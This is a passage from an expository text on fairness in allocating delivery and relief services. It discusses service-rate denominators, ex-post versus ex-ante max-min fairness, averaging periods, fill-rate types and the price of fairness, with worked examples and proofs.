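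Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same distortion in measures of how unequally an algorithm performs across groups. They split 5,000 simulated people into equal groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150. Every measure they tested, including the gap between the best and worst groups, overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. So a lower minimum rate among 40 postcodes than among ten districts does not by itself show that any postcode is neglected.

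One remedy is to count over a longer period. After ten days, each of the ten regions has 200 requests, and the expected lowest rate rises to about 0.45. Another is to calculate how often low rates occur by chance. If every region has a true rate of 0.5 and 20 requests a day, the lowest rate is 0.2 or less on about 6% of days. One such day is weak evidence of neglect, but several in a month would be strong evidence if the same region has the lowest rate each time.

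Lum and colleagues propose a correction for the variance between groups. In the notation for service rates, with $\bar r$ as the simple average of the $J$ regional rates, the corrected variance is

$$\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \frac{r_j(1-r_j)}{n_j}.$$

The second term estimates how much variation chance would cause. In the ten-region example both terms are close to 0.0125, so the difference is near zero, as it should be. The correction helps a planner judge whether the regions differ at all, but it does not identify which region has the lowest true rate.

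Leaving small regions out is simpler. NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2015) on ambulance performance did this for the Isle of Wight, whose figures vary more than those of other trusts because it is small. When the island had the highest or lowest figure, the summary table showed the next-highest or next-lowest trust instead and mentioned the island in a footnote. This avoids false alarms, but Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups can further marginalise already marginal people. The risk is serious for a max-min planner because sparse regions are the most likely both to be neglected and to fall below a minimum sample size.

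### Requests, residents or need

Even with fixed regions, a service rate depends on whose requests the planner counts. Suppose the vans meet 30 of 100 requests in one region, and 40 of the disappointed customers give up ordering. The next month the vans meet 30 of 60, so the rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5 although nobody is better served. If another region has a rate of 0.4, it is now the worst-off, and the planner will move vans to it. If better service instead brings those 40 customers back and the vans meet 45 of 100 requests, the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.45 although 15 more people get a delivery.

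A place outside the service area has no service rate, because no requests are made there and zero divided by zero is undefined. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every group makes at least one request each day. A real operator could raise its lowest reported rate by dropping poorly served regions from the service area. In Chen and colleagues' city, with rates of 0.05 and 0.62, removing the sparse region would raise the lowest reported rate to at least 0.62. The ZIP codes Amazon excluded in 2016 would likewise have been missing from any table of its same-day service rates.

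Unreported demand causes a similar problem in public services. Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, studied how fast New York's parks department inspects damaged or dangerous street trees after residents report them. The delays differed between boroughs, and the department never inspected some reported trees. Measuring from the report leaves out the time before anyone complains, which also varies by area. Liu and Garg note that the city could instead try to equalise the time from incident to inspection, using estimates of local reporting delays.

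Counting reports rather than fallen trees can change which district is worse off. Suppose two districts each have 100 fallen trees. Residents of the first report all of them, and the city inspects 40. Residents of the second report 50, and the city inspects 25. The first district has the lower service rate per report (0.4 against 0.5), but the second has the lower rate per fallen tree (0.25 against 0.4).

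Population is the usual alternative denominator when nobody records refused requests. Health researchers often measure access as the ratio of providers to residents within reach, a method that *Enhancing Health Care Accessibility and Equity Through a Geoprocessing Toolbox* (2024) applies to kidney dialysis. A census includes people who have given up asking, but it also includes people who don't need the service. The number of people who need the service would be a better denominator, but planners usually have to estimate it. In the invented example below, a different region is worst off under each denominator.

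| Region | Residents | Estimated need | Requests | Met | Met per request | Met per resident | Met per need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 40 | **0.40** | 0.020 | 0.40 |
| B | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.030 | **0.15** |
| C | 4,000 | 80 | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | **0.009** | 0.45 |

Region C ranks last by population only because few of its residents need the service. In region B, most people with a need have not asked, so a planner who counts requests would overlook them. Using need makes the most sense where refusals discourage people from asking or where reporting habits differ between regions. It makes less sense if the estimates are poor, because errors in estimated need can send vans to the wrong region, just as missing requests can. For a dispatcher working through a single day, a practical compromise is to set the denominator beforehand to the expected number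 of requests, so that a quiet afternoon does not change a region's standing.

Chicago's scooters show that low early use can be mistaken for low demand. In the 2020 trial, 90% of the priority area was within a five-minute walk of a scooter, but only 23% of trips began there, Utility Dive reported. In the same priority areas, the share was 36% for May to December 2022 and 42% in 2023, about equal to the areas' share of the city's population, according to the FHWA report. FHWA takes the growth as a sign of demand. Some of it may have other causes, since the 2020 trial lasted only five months and took place during the pandemic. Still, the growth is a reason not to treat the first year's trips as a measure of need.

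### Equal treatment and the size of the service area

A company that chooses its own service area can satisfy a rule of equal treatment by serving fewer places. Banerjee, Erera and colleagues (2022) argue this in *Who Has Access to E-Commerce and When?*, using a model of same-day delivery. Orders arrive evenly across the area from 9 am, and each van leaves once, carrying everything ordered since the previous departure, and must return by 6 pm. A round to $n$ customers spread over an area $A$ takes time proportional to $\sqrt{An}$. A larger area therefore brings in orders faster but forces the company to stop taking them earlier.

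With two vans and the same order deadline for everyone, the company serves the most customers by covering a radius of 7.83 miles until 12:36 pm. If the company can change the area during the day, it does better by taking orders from up to 8.75 miles away until 10:39 am, then only from within 6.48 miles until 1:06 pm. This raises the total from 221 orders to 230. In a case study of Phoenix, Arizona, a flexible area gave about 23% more customers some access and served 2.5% more orders. Customers in a ring of 49 square miles were worse off because their deadline moved from 12:36 pm to 10:39 am.

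Banerjee and colleagues conclude that studies requiring equal service, including Chen and colleagues' work, implicitly restrict the area served. They add that the flexible design is fairer by the maximin standard, because it gives distant customers some service instead of none.

The conclusion depends on which equal design one compares with the flexible design. Among equal designs, the 7.83-mile area serves the most orders, but the same equations also allow a common deadline of about 11:50 am for everyone within 8.75 miles. The vans then serve about 217 orders, 2% fewer than with the 7.83-mile area and 6% fewer than with the flexible design. The table shows the share of orders met in each ring, assuming that customers would order at a constant rate until 6 pm if they could.

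| Design | Within 6.48 miles | 6.48 to 7.83 miles | 7.83 to 8.75 miles | Orders served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal deadline, smaller area | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 221 |
| Flexible area | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 230 |
| Equal deadline, larger area | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 217 |

Among these three designs, the equal deadline across the larger area ranks highest under the max-min objective, provided that the planner counts everyone within 8.75 miles. The area shrinks when the planner wants to serve the most orders and may leave people out of the comparison. If the planner counts only orders that customers were allowed to place, all three designs have a service rate of 1 everywhere in the model, and the max-min objective cannot distinguish them.

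Banerjee and colleagues are right that a rule of equal service is incomplete until someone decides how far it extends. Without a limit, some customers are always too far away to serve, so the lowest rate is zero whatever the company does. The company has a reason to draw the limit close to its depot, but a regulator can set the limit instead, or the company can commit to one publicly, as Amazon did in 2016 when it promised to cover every ZIP code in its 27 cities.

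## The worst rate on each day and the worst average rate

When demand varies from day to day, a planner can take the lowest regional rate on each day and average those rates, or average each region's rate over all days and take the lowest average. The two results differ. In the example of ten equally served regions with 20 requests each, every region's rate averages 0.5, but the lowest rate on each day averages about 0.33. A planner who wants to help the worst-off region has to decide which of these numbers to raise.

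Let $r_j$ be region $j$'s rate on a given day, and let $E$ be the average over possible days and any random choices the planner makes. The expected worst rate is $E[\min_j r_j]$. Researchers call it ex-post fairness because it uses the worst rate on each day, after the outcome is known. They call the worst expected rate, $\min_j E[r_j]$, ex-ante fairness because it uses the rate each region can expect beforehand.

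The expected worst rate can never be the larger of the two. On any day, $\min_i r_i \le r_j$ for every region $j$. Averaging both sides gives $E[\min_i r_i] \le E[r_j]$ for every $j$, including the region with the lowest average, so

$$E\big[\min_i r_i\big] \le \min_j E[r_j].$$

In *Fair Dynamic Rationing*, Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz (2021) explain that the expected worst rate and the worst expected rate are equal only if the same region has the lowest rate, or ties for it, every day. If they differ, the worst-off region changes from day to day. For a given expected worst rate, Manshadi and colleagues therefore prefer a higher worst expected rate, since it means less systematic bias against any one recipient.

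### One van, two regions and a coin

Suppose two regions make one request each per day and the van has time for only one. Whatever the dispatcher does, at least one region has a rate of 0 that day. *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* (Averbakh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same situation to show that no policy can guarantee both groups any positive share of their demand on every occasion. The expected worst daily rate is 0 for every policy, including one that always serves region A, so it gives the dispatcher no reason to share the van between the regions.

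The worst expected rate does distinguish between policies. Always serving A scores 0. Flipping a fair coin each morning gives both regions an expected rate of 0.5, which is the best possible because the two expected rates can't add up to more than 1.

Randomising between policies can improve the worst expected rate but not the expected worst rate. If a planner flips a coin to choose between any two policies for the day, the expected worst rate is the average of what the two policies achieve separately, so it can't exceed the better one. The worst expected rate can be higher than under either policy alone. For example, it is 0 under "always A" and 0 under "always B", but 0.5 under a coin flip between them.

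Ma, MacRury and Stein (2025), in *Forward-backward Contention Resolution Schemes for Fair Rationing*, apply this to a mobile food pantry that visits a string of towns. Driving the route backwards on half the days adds no distance and stops the same towns from always coming last. When partial deliveries count, their method guarantees every town about 62% of any expected service levels that a planner who knew all the demands in advance could provide. The guarantee is 50% if the direction is fixed. They note that a random order does not help with ex-post objectives.

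Manshadi and colleagues object that a policy can do well ex ante and still produce an unfair outcome every day, as the coin flip does. In *Group-level Fairness Maximization in Online Bipartite Matching*, Ma, Xu and Xu (2020) propose an intermediate measure called "short-run fairness". Given each day's actual requests, it averages each region's rate over the planner's random choices and then takes the lowest. The coin flip therefore counts as half a delivery to each region and scores 0.5 every day. Ma, Xu and Xu point out that without this averaging, any deterministic policy would score zero at peak times, when many small groups compete for too little capacity.

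The worst average rate counts a chance of service as if it were partial service. That seems acceptable for parcels but harder to accept for ventilators, although a patient who loses a fair draw has still been treated better than one who never had a chance. In practice, people in a region that goes unserved today also can't tell whether they lost a fair draw or someone favoured another region. Ma, MacRury and Stein make the related point, in favour of ex-post fairness for one-time allocations, that anyone can calculate the lowest realised rate from a single outcome without knowing the probabilities.

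### How many days to count together

The coin looks better if the planner adds up requests and deliveries over a longer period. Over ten days each region makes ten requests. If the coin picks region A on $k$ of those days, the lower of the two rates is $\min(k, 10-k)/10$, and its expected value is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\frac{\min(k,10-k)}{2^{10}} \approx 0.377.$$

Taking turns gives each region five deliveries, so the worst rate is exactly 0.5. The coin falls short of that only because chance can give one region more deliveries than the other. The table also includes a policy that serves one region for 50 days and then the other for 50.

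| Days counted together | Coin flip | Taking turns | 50 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.377 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.460 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coin's score keeps rising towards 0.5, its worst expected rate. Averbakh and colleagues rely on the same law of large numbers. If a food bank repeats a policy over many independent days, each group's pooled rate converges to its expected deliveries divided by its expected demand. In this example, a planner who chooses a longer accounting period therefore moves from ex-post fairness towards ex-ante fairness.

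Averaging over too long a period can hide serious neglect, as the last column shows. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of dividing 80,000 vaccine doses between two countries. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for two months. The other sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Each country gets 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, B gets none in the first two months, when protection may matter most. The paper therefore distinguishes long-term fairness, judged only at the end, from periodic fairness, judged at regular intervals, and anytime fairness, judged after every step.

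Comparing rates over regular intervals can still miss long gaps in service. If a dispatcher serves A on days 1 to 5, B on days 6 to 15 and A on days 16 to 20, each ten-day period shows equal rates, yet A goes ten days in a row without a delivery. Windows that start on every possible day would catch this. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, use such windows to define perfect alternation among $n$ competitors for a single prize, in which each competitor wins exactly once in every run of $n$ consecutive rounds. They found that competitors acting at random could score above 0.9 out of 1 on an ordinary comparison of cumulative rewards. In the two-region example, the coin leaves one region or the other unserved for the next five days with probability 1/16, which never happens when the regions take turns.

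A longer period gives the planner more freedom. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) argues that requiring fairness in every time slot is restrictive, and that requiring it only over the whole horizon leaves room for more efficient allocations. Suppose a van works eight hours a day, needs two hours for the round trip to either of two regions, and makes ten deliveries an hour there. Each region has 60 orders a day, and any not delivered by evening lapse.

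If the van visits both regions every day, it has four hours left for deliveries and serves 20 of the 60 customers in each region, a rate of one third. If it visits them on alternate days, it has six hours left and serves all 60 customers in one region. Over two days, alternating serves more customers in total and raises the lowest rate from one third to one half, but every day it refuses everyone in one region.

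The reverse does not hold, since rates of at least one third on both days guarantee at least one third over the two days together. *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (2023) draws a similar distinction between allocations that are fair in every round and those that are fair only overall. A sensible length for the averaging period depends on how well later service makes up for a refusal today. Someone who is refused a book may be content to order it again tomorrow, but a double ration next month does not help a family that needs food this week.

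### Why a fair planner needs a record

To take turns, the dispatcher must know which region the van served yesterday. A calendar is enough if both regions order every day. But when orders come at random, region A may have no order on its day and the van may serve B twice in a row, so the dispatcher needs a running count for each region. With neither a calendar nor a record, the dispatcher faces the same situation every morning and can only make the same choice or flip the same coin. No such policy can beat the fair coin's 0.377 over ten days.

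Alamdari and colleagues call fairness of this kind non-Markovian, because it depends on past allocations as well as the present situation. The remedy is to add a summary of the past to the state, as Chen and colleagues did with their dispatcher's running counts. COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid vaccines, similarly fed past allocations into its algorithm, aiming for participating countries to progress at the same rate.

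### Three ways to average a fill rate

Even for a single recipient, one must also choose how to measure service. Suppose a village asks for 10 boxes of food one week and gets all 10, then asks for 90 the next week and gets 30. Ma, MacRury and Stein set out three measures, which operations researchers call types I, II and III.

| Type | Calculation | Result for the village | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
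| I | Share of weeks in which the village gets everything it asked for | 0.50 | A partial delivery is useless, as for a factory that needs its whole order before it can start |
| II | Total received divided by total requested (ratio of averages) | 0.40 | Deliveries recur, and a good week can make up for a bad one |
| III | Average of the weekly fill rates (average of ratios) | 0.67 | Each occasion matters separately, as in emergency relief |

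The differences can also be large in ordinary records. In an example from *Validation of Inventory models for Single-echelon Supply Chain using Discrete-event Simulation* (2018), the stock lasted through 24 of 28 ordering cycles, a type I service level of 86%. But only 520 of the 16,990 units ordered were missing, so the type II level was 97%.

Averbakh and colleagues show that the average of ratios can be very misleading when demand is rare. Suppose one group asks for one unit every day, while another asks for 100 units on one day in a hundred and nothing on the other days. Their average demands are equal. If a planner never gives the second group anything, its average fill rate is still 0.99, because by convention a day without demand counts as fully served. The ratio of averages is 0, which describes the group's service better.

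Leaving out the empty days would also correct this example, so the error comes more from the convention for those days than from the averaging. The ratio of averages can also be high for a region that rarely gets service. If a region makes one request on each of 99 days and 99 requests on the hundredth, a van that comes only on the hundredth day meets half of all requests, for a ratio of 0.5. The average of the daily rates is 0.01, which better describes a region that gets no service on 99 days out of 100.

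Mixing the two kinds of average can also reverse the inequality between ex-post and ex-ante fairness. Ma, Xu and Xu use the ratio of averages for long-run fairness and daily ratios for short-run fairness. In their example, a planner can serve one customer a day in a single region, and the number of daily requests follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model of random arrivals, with an average of one. The ratio of averages is about 0.63, and the average of daily ratios is about 0.85. With only one region, no region can be worse off than another, so the whole difference comes from the method of averaging. The two-line proof still holds because it uses the same daily rates on both sides of the inequality.

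### Max-min objectives and the gap between regions

Gao and colleagues tested whether max-min objectives reduce inequality between recipients. They measured inequality as the highest fill rate minus the lowest. Their ex-post disparity is the average daily gap, and their ex-ante disparity is the gap between the highest and lowest average fill rates. Both measures use the average of ratios.

They compared two objectives for a driver who learns each site's demand on arrival. The one they call Ex-Post is the expected worst rate. The other, Forward, ignores the sites already visited and weighs the current fill rate against what the driver can expect for the rest of the route. With three stops and fill rates $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the two objectives are

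$$E[\min(f_1,f_2,f_3)] \quad\text{and}\quad E\big[\min\big(f_1,\,E[\min(f_2,f_3)\mid d_1,d_2]\big)\big],$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the demands at the first two stops. Forward is not the worst expected rate, although it serves a similar purpose. Maximising the worst expected rate exactly is much harder, as Ma, MacRury and Stein explain, because the lowest fill rate so far no longer tells the planner enough about the past.

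The two objectives lead to different behaviour after a bad start. Suppose the driver gives the first village a fill rate of 0.3 for fear of heavy demand later, and the second village then asks for little. Under Ex-Post, the day's lowest rate can no longer exceed 0.3, so the driver gains nothing by giving the second village a higher rate and keeps the rest in reserve. Under Forward, the first village's rate no longer counts, so the driver can be more generous. This generosity tends to widen the gap between the villages' rates that day. But according to Gao and colleagues, Ex-Post's caution systematically leaves later sites with lower fill rates, which widens the gap between the sites' average rates.

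Their simulations covered 7,776 cases with three to six sites, and the results fit this account. At an efficiency of about 95%, meaning that the driver hands out about 95% of the stock on average, Ex-Post did about 3% better on ex-post disparity, and Forward did about 5% better on ex-ante disparity.

Neither objective reliably kept the gaps between sites small. Gao and colleagues increased the stock from 10% to 60% of average total demand in cases where sites had different demand patterns. Both objectives rose throughout, but ex-post disparity grew to 25% and ex-ante disparity to 7%. They conclude that practitioners should be cautious about treating a max-min objective as a stand-in for fairness.

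That warning applies mainly to planners who want equality. When there is almost no stock, every site's fill rate is near zero, so the gap has to be small. If two sites' rates rise from 0.1 each to 0.35 and 0.60, a gap of 0.25 opens, but the worse-off site's rate is three and a half times what it was, which is what a max-min planner wants. The comparison also mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of having more stock.

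A better test holds the stock fixed. With stock equal to 60% of average demand and the worst possible order of visits, the policy that maximises Forward had an ex-post disparity about 8% larger than a simple proportional rule did. In this case, the planner gets a higher value of the objective but more unequal deliveries from the same stock. Choosing a good order of visits reduced both kinds of disparity far more than refining the amounts delivered.

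Gao and colleagues recommend Ex-Post for one-off distribution, such as disaster relief, where nobody can correct a bad outcome later. For recurring distribution, such as a weekly food bank, they recommend Forward, because recipients care more about their average over time. This advice is reasonable, but the measured advantages are only a few per cent. They also come from simulations of small networks in which the driver knows the probabilities of demand at every site. The advice for recurring distribution assumes that later weeks can make up for a bad one, so a food bank whose clients have no other source of food may have good reason to use Ex-Post every week.

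## How much total service the worst-off region can cost

Whichever worst rate a planner raises, the extra van time must come from other customers. Suppose a fleet has 100 van-hours a day and two regions make 60 requests each. A request takes one hour of van time in the near region and three in the far region. Meeting every request would take 240 hours, so the planner must refuse many. Fractions of a request below are averages over many similar days.

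A planner who wants the greatest total serves the near region first, because a request there takes one hour instead of three. All 60 near requests take 60 hours, and the other 40 hours cover 13.3 far requests, for a total of 73.3. Under maximin, the two regions' service rates must be equal. Meeting one request in each region takes four hours, so the fleet meets 25 in each, or 50 in total.

Proportional fairness lies between these two. It maximises the product of the rates, like Nash's bargaining solution. Li, Motoki and Zhang (2024), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations*, describe it by a test that no move to another feasible allocation makes the sum of everyone's percentage gains and losses positive. In the example, proportional fairness gives each region 50 van-hours, enough for 50 near requests and 16.7 far ones. Serving one more far request would then gain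 the far region 6%, but it would displace three near requests and lose the near region 6%, so no shift gives a positive sum. The allocation with the greatest total fails the test, because the same exchange there would gain the far region 7.5% and lose the near region only 5%.

The price of fairness is the fraction of the greatest possible total that the planner gives up. If $S$ is the greatest total and $F$ is the total under the fair rule, it equals

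$$\frac{S-F}{S}.$$

Li and colleagues also use a counterpart, the price of efficiency, which is the fraction by which the lowest rate falls short of the best achievable lowest rate.

| Rule | Near rate | Far rate | Requests met | Price of fairness | Price of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 1 | 0.222 | 73.3 | 0 | 46.7% |
| Proportional fairness | 0.833 | 0.278 | 66.7 | 9.1% | 33.3% |
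| Maximin | 0.417 | 0.417 | 50 | 31.8% | 0 |

The choice affects more people than the net loss shows. Moving from the greatest total to maximin serves 11.7 more far requests and 35 fewer near ones, so three customers lose a delivery for each one who gains one. Harsanyi objected to this kind of exchange. A planner with money could avoid it by paying for 35 more van-hours, for a total of 135, which would raise the far rate to 0.417 while still meeting every near request.

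### What makes the loss large

The loss in this example occurs because far requests take longer than near ones. If a far request also took one hour, the planner could divide the 100 hours in any way without changing the total, so maximin would not reduce it. The table keeps the 100 van-hours and the 60 requests in each region and changes only the time for a far request.

| Hours per far request | Greatest total | Total under maximin | Price of fairness |
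|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 66.7 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 73.3 | 50 | 31.8% |
| 5 | 68 | 33.3 | 51.0% |
| 10 | 64 | 18.2 | 71.6% |

The price of fairness also depends on how scarce van-hours are. When each far request again takes three hours and the fleet has 60 van-hours or fewer, a planner maximizing total service serves only the near region, and maximin halves the total. The price of fairness falls to 31.8% with 100 van-hours, 16.7% with 150 and 6.3% with 200. It reaches zero at 240, when the fleet can meet every request. It is therefore highest when capacity is shortest, which is also when maximizing the total neglects the far region most.

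Regions can also differ in how predictable their demand is. *Fair Resource Allocation for Demands* (2021) reports a result by Donahue and Kleinberg on a planner who must place stock in each region before knowing its demand. Equal service does not reduce total service if the regions' demand distributions are scaled copies of each other. Suppose region A needs 10 or 30 boxes with equal probability, region B needs 20 or 60, and the planner has 45. Placing 15 in A and 30 in B meets 62.5% of average demand in each region. It also maximizes the average number of boxes used, at 37.5, because the last box in A is as likely to be used as the last box in B.

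Now suppose B always needs exactly 40 boxes, the same average as before, and the planner has 40 to place. Every box placed in B will be used, as will the first ten in A, but each further box in A has only a 50% chance of being used. The planner can achieve the highest expected total, 40, by placing 10 boxes in A and 30 in B. Equalising the rates at 62.5% requires placing 15 in A and 25 in B, which lowers the expected total by 6.3%, to 37.5, even though every box costs the same to deliver.

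### The worst case

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis proved in *The Price of Fairness* how large the loss can be in general. Their theorem covers any problem in which a planner divides benefits among $n$ parties, provided that two conditions hold. The planner must be able to average feasible allocations, so that the set of possible results is convex, and every party must have the same best achievable result. The price of fairness is then at most

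$$1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}\ \text{ for max-min fairness,}\qquad 1-\frac{2\sqrt n-1}{n}\ \text{ for proportional fairness.}$$

| Regions | Limit for max-min fairness | Limit for proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 25.0% |
| 9 | 64.0% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% |

The max-min limit follows from an argument about dividing the fleet's time. Let every region's best rate be 1, and let $u_j$ be region $j$'s rate under the plan with the greatest sum of rates, $S$. The planner runs that plan for a share $w$ of the time, and for each region $j$ runs the plan that serves it best for a share $w(1-u_j)$. Region $j$'s rate is then at least

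$$w\,u_j + w(1-u_j) = w.$$

The shares must add up to 1, which gives $w = 1/(n+1-S)$. Every region can therefore have at least this rate, so the sum under maximin is at least $n/(n+1-S)$. As a fraction of the greatest sum, it is at least

$$\frac{n}{S\,(n+1-S)}.$$

The denominator is largest when $S=(n+1)/2$, and substituting that value gives $4n/(n+1)^2$.

The percentage test provides a similar argument for proportional fairness. Compare the proportionally fair allocation with a plan that gives one region its best rate of 1. The percentage changes cannot add up to more than zero, which is possible only if that region already has a rate of at least $1/n$. Next, suppose the greatest-total plan fully serves $k$ regions and ignores the rest. Applying the test to that plan shows that those $k$ regions have an average rate of at least $k/n$ under proportional fairness. The fraction of the total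 that survives is then at least

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(k+\frac{n}{k}-1\right),$$

which is smallest at $k=\sqrt n$.

The worst case for maximin can occur in a city with nine regions of 100 requests each. Five regions lie along one road, and the fleet can serve all of them fully in a day. The other four are isolated, and each would take the whole fleet a day to serve. The greatest possible total is 500 requests, all along the road. A max-min planner divides the day into five equal parts, one for the road and one for each isolated region. Every region's service rate is then 0.2, so the total is 180 requests and the loss is 64%, which is the limit for nine regions.

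In the same city, proportional fairness gives the road five ninths of the time and each isolated region one ninth. It meets about 322 requests, a loss of 36%. The rate in the four isolated regions falls from 0.2 to 0.11, so they receive 36 fewer deliveries, but total deliveries rise by 142.

The limits rise with $n$ because more regions allow a larger contrast between places that can share a trip and places that cannot. If all the regions take the same resources to serve, maximin loses no total service for any number of regions, so drawing more boundaries on a map does not always make the loss large.

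### Why the van-hours example exceeds the limit

The price of fairness in the van-hours example is 31.8%, almost three times the limit of 11.1% for two regions. The theorem behind that limit does not apply here because the regions' best achievable rates differ. If the fleet spent all 100 hours on one region, it could meet every near request but only 33.3 far ones, so the best rates are 1 for the near region and 0.556 for the far region.

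For comparison, suppose each region makes 50 requests and a far request takes two hours. The fleet could meet all of either region's requests if it served only that region. The most it can meet in total is 75 (50 near and 25 far). Under maximin it meets 33.3 in each region, or 66.7 in total, which is a loss of exactly one ninth (about 11.1%).

The time-sharing argument also works for two equally large regions with unequal best rates. If the lower best rate is a fraction $b$ of the higher, the price of max-min fairness on raw rates is at most

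$$\left(\frac{2-b}{2+b}\right)^2.$$

The limit is 11.1% when $b=1$. For the example's $b=0.556$ it is 31.9%, so the loss in the van-hours example is close to the largest possible for two regions with those best rates. The limit rises to 60% at $b=0.25$ and 82% at $b=0.1$. Later research has found tight limits for any number of parties with unequal best results. Dividing each rate by its best value, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does, restores the theorem's condition, but the theorem then limits only the loss in the sum of the normalised rates. In the example, that sum falls by 10.7%, while the number of requests met falls by 20.5%.

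Unequal demand creates a separate difficulty, because the theorem uses an unweighted sum of the parties' results. If those results are service rates, their sum measures total service only when every region makes the same number of requests. Suppose a dense region makes 400 requests, a sparse one makes 100, and fully serving either would take the whole fleet. Serving each region half the time gives two rates of 0.5, which add up to 1, the same as serving only the dense region. The theorem's measure is unchanged, but the number of requests met falls from 400 to 250, a loss of 37.5%.

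Without convexity, equal best rates do not limit how much total service maximin can lose. Suppose one van makes a single round a day, and two regions make 100 requests each. A northern round meets every request in the north and 10% of those in the south. A southern round does the reverse, and a round on the ring road between them meets 11% in each. Maximin applied to a single day selects the ring road because its lowest regional rate is 11%, compared with 10% for the other two rounds. The van then meets 22 requests instead of 110, a loss of 80%.

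Alternating the northern and southern rounds would meet 55% of requests in each region over two days without reducing total service, but a rule applied to each day separately does not allow this.

Convexity can fail for other reasons. Li and colleagues studied an organisation that buys electricity for a group of households, where the price everyone pays rises with the amount the group buys. The set of possible benefits was not always convex, even when simple quadratic formulas described how much households value electricity. They could still find fair allocations by solving a convex problem for each possible total purchase and comparing the answers.

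### Large random markets

Worst-case limits describe the least favourable city that fits the assumptions, and a typical case can be much better. In *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, Glazner and Leshem (2026) studied people who receive indivisible goods, with each person's value for each good drawn independently from the same distribution. They proved that the price of max-min fairness tends to zero as the numbers of people and goods grow in a fixed proportion, if the distribution has light tails, meaning that extremely high values are rare enough. The price also tends to zero if the number of people stays fixed while the number of goods grows, as long as the values have a finite mean and variance.

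For $N$ people and $N$ goods, the proof links each person to every good they value at or above a chosen threshold. Everyone can receive a good worth at least the threshold exactly when these links allow a complete pairing of people with goods. Erdős and Rényi proved that in a large random network such a pairing almost certainly exists when the probability of a link is slightly above $\ln N/N$, and almost certainly does not exist when it is slightly below. With 100 people, $\ln N/N$ is about 0.046. The planner can therefore set the threshold so high that a typical person values only four or five of the 100 goods above it, and still expect to give nearly everyone a good worth about that much.

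If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest value under maximin is about 0.954. Giving every good to whoever values it most would produce an average of about 0.990 per person, so maximin lowers the average by roughly 4% at most. The loss is small because everyone has a few goods they value highly, and these usually differ from other people's.

The convergence can be slow. For exponentially distributed values, which have no upper limit, the lowest value is close to $\ln N-\ln\ln N$, while the greatest average is close to $\ln N+0.58$. With a million people, these are 11.2 and 14.4, so this comparison shows only that the loss is at most about 22%. The actual loss is likely to be smaller because many people get more than the lowest value. Glazner and Leshem say that for unbounded distributions one of the ratios behind their result may approach its limit "remarkably slowly".

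Regional delivery violates the most important assumption, that values come from the same distribution for everyone. In the van-hours example, each hour serves one request in the near region or a third of a request in the far one. Suppose instead that traffic changed at random, so that in each van-hour either region was equally likely to be the quick one to serve. Sending each van to the quick region would then meet about 50 requests in each, so the planner could aim for the greatest total and still treat the regions almost equally. This doesn't work when one region is always farther away, because that region is never the quick one.

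Other assumptions are doubtful too. Rain or congestion can slow every region at once, so van-hours are not independent. A city may have five districts rather than thousands, although a fixed number would be enough if the other assumptions held. The theorem also assumes that the planner knows all the values before assigning anything, but a dispatcher who must answer each order immediately doesn't know them. Glazner and Leshem list dependent and unequal values among the extensions still to be worked out.

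The result is most relevant to regions that need similar hours per request and are unlucky at different times, such as similar neighbourhoods around a central depot. For such regions, there is little reason to fear that maximin must ruin total service. For a sparse suburb at the end of a long road, the table of hours per request is a better guide.

### A weighted sum or a guaranteed floor

A planner who finds 31.8% too expensive, but does not want to leave the far region at 0.222, needs a rule for choosing something in between. One common rule is to maximise a weighted sum of the total service rate and the lowest regional rate,

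$$(1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{total}}+\lambda\, r_{\min},$$

where the fairness weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. It seems natural to expect a moderate weight to give a moderate result, but in the van-hours example it never does.

When the planner uses all 100 hours, a far rate of $r$ leaves a near rate of $5/3-3r$. The number of requests met is $100-120r$, so the total rate is $5/6-r$. The far region has the lowest rate for any $r$ between 0.222 and 0.417, and the weighted sum is

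$$(1-\lambda)\left(\tfrac56-r\right)+\lambda r=\tfrac56(1-\lambda)+(2\lambda-1)\,r.$$

If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the coefficient of $r$ is negative and the best choice is the smallest $r$, 0.222. If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, the best choice is the largest, 0.417. At 0.5, all values from 0.222 to 0.417 are equally good. A planner who raises the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 switches from the allocation with the greatest total to the full maximin allocation, and loses 23 deliveries a day.

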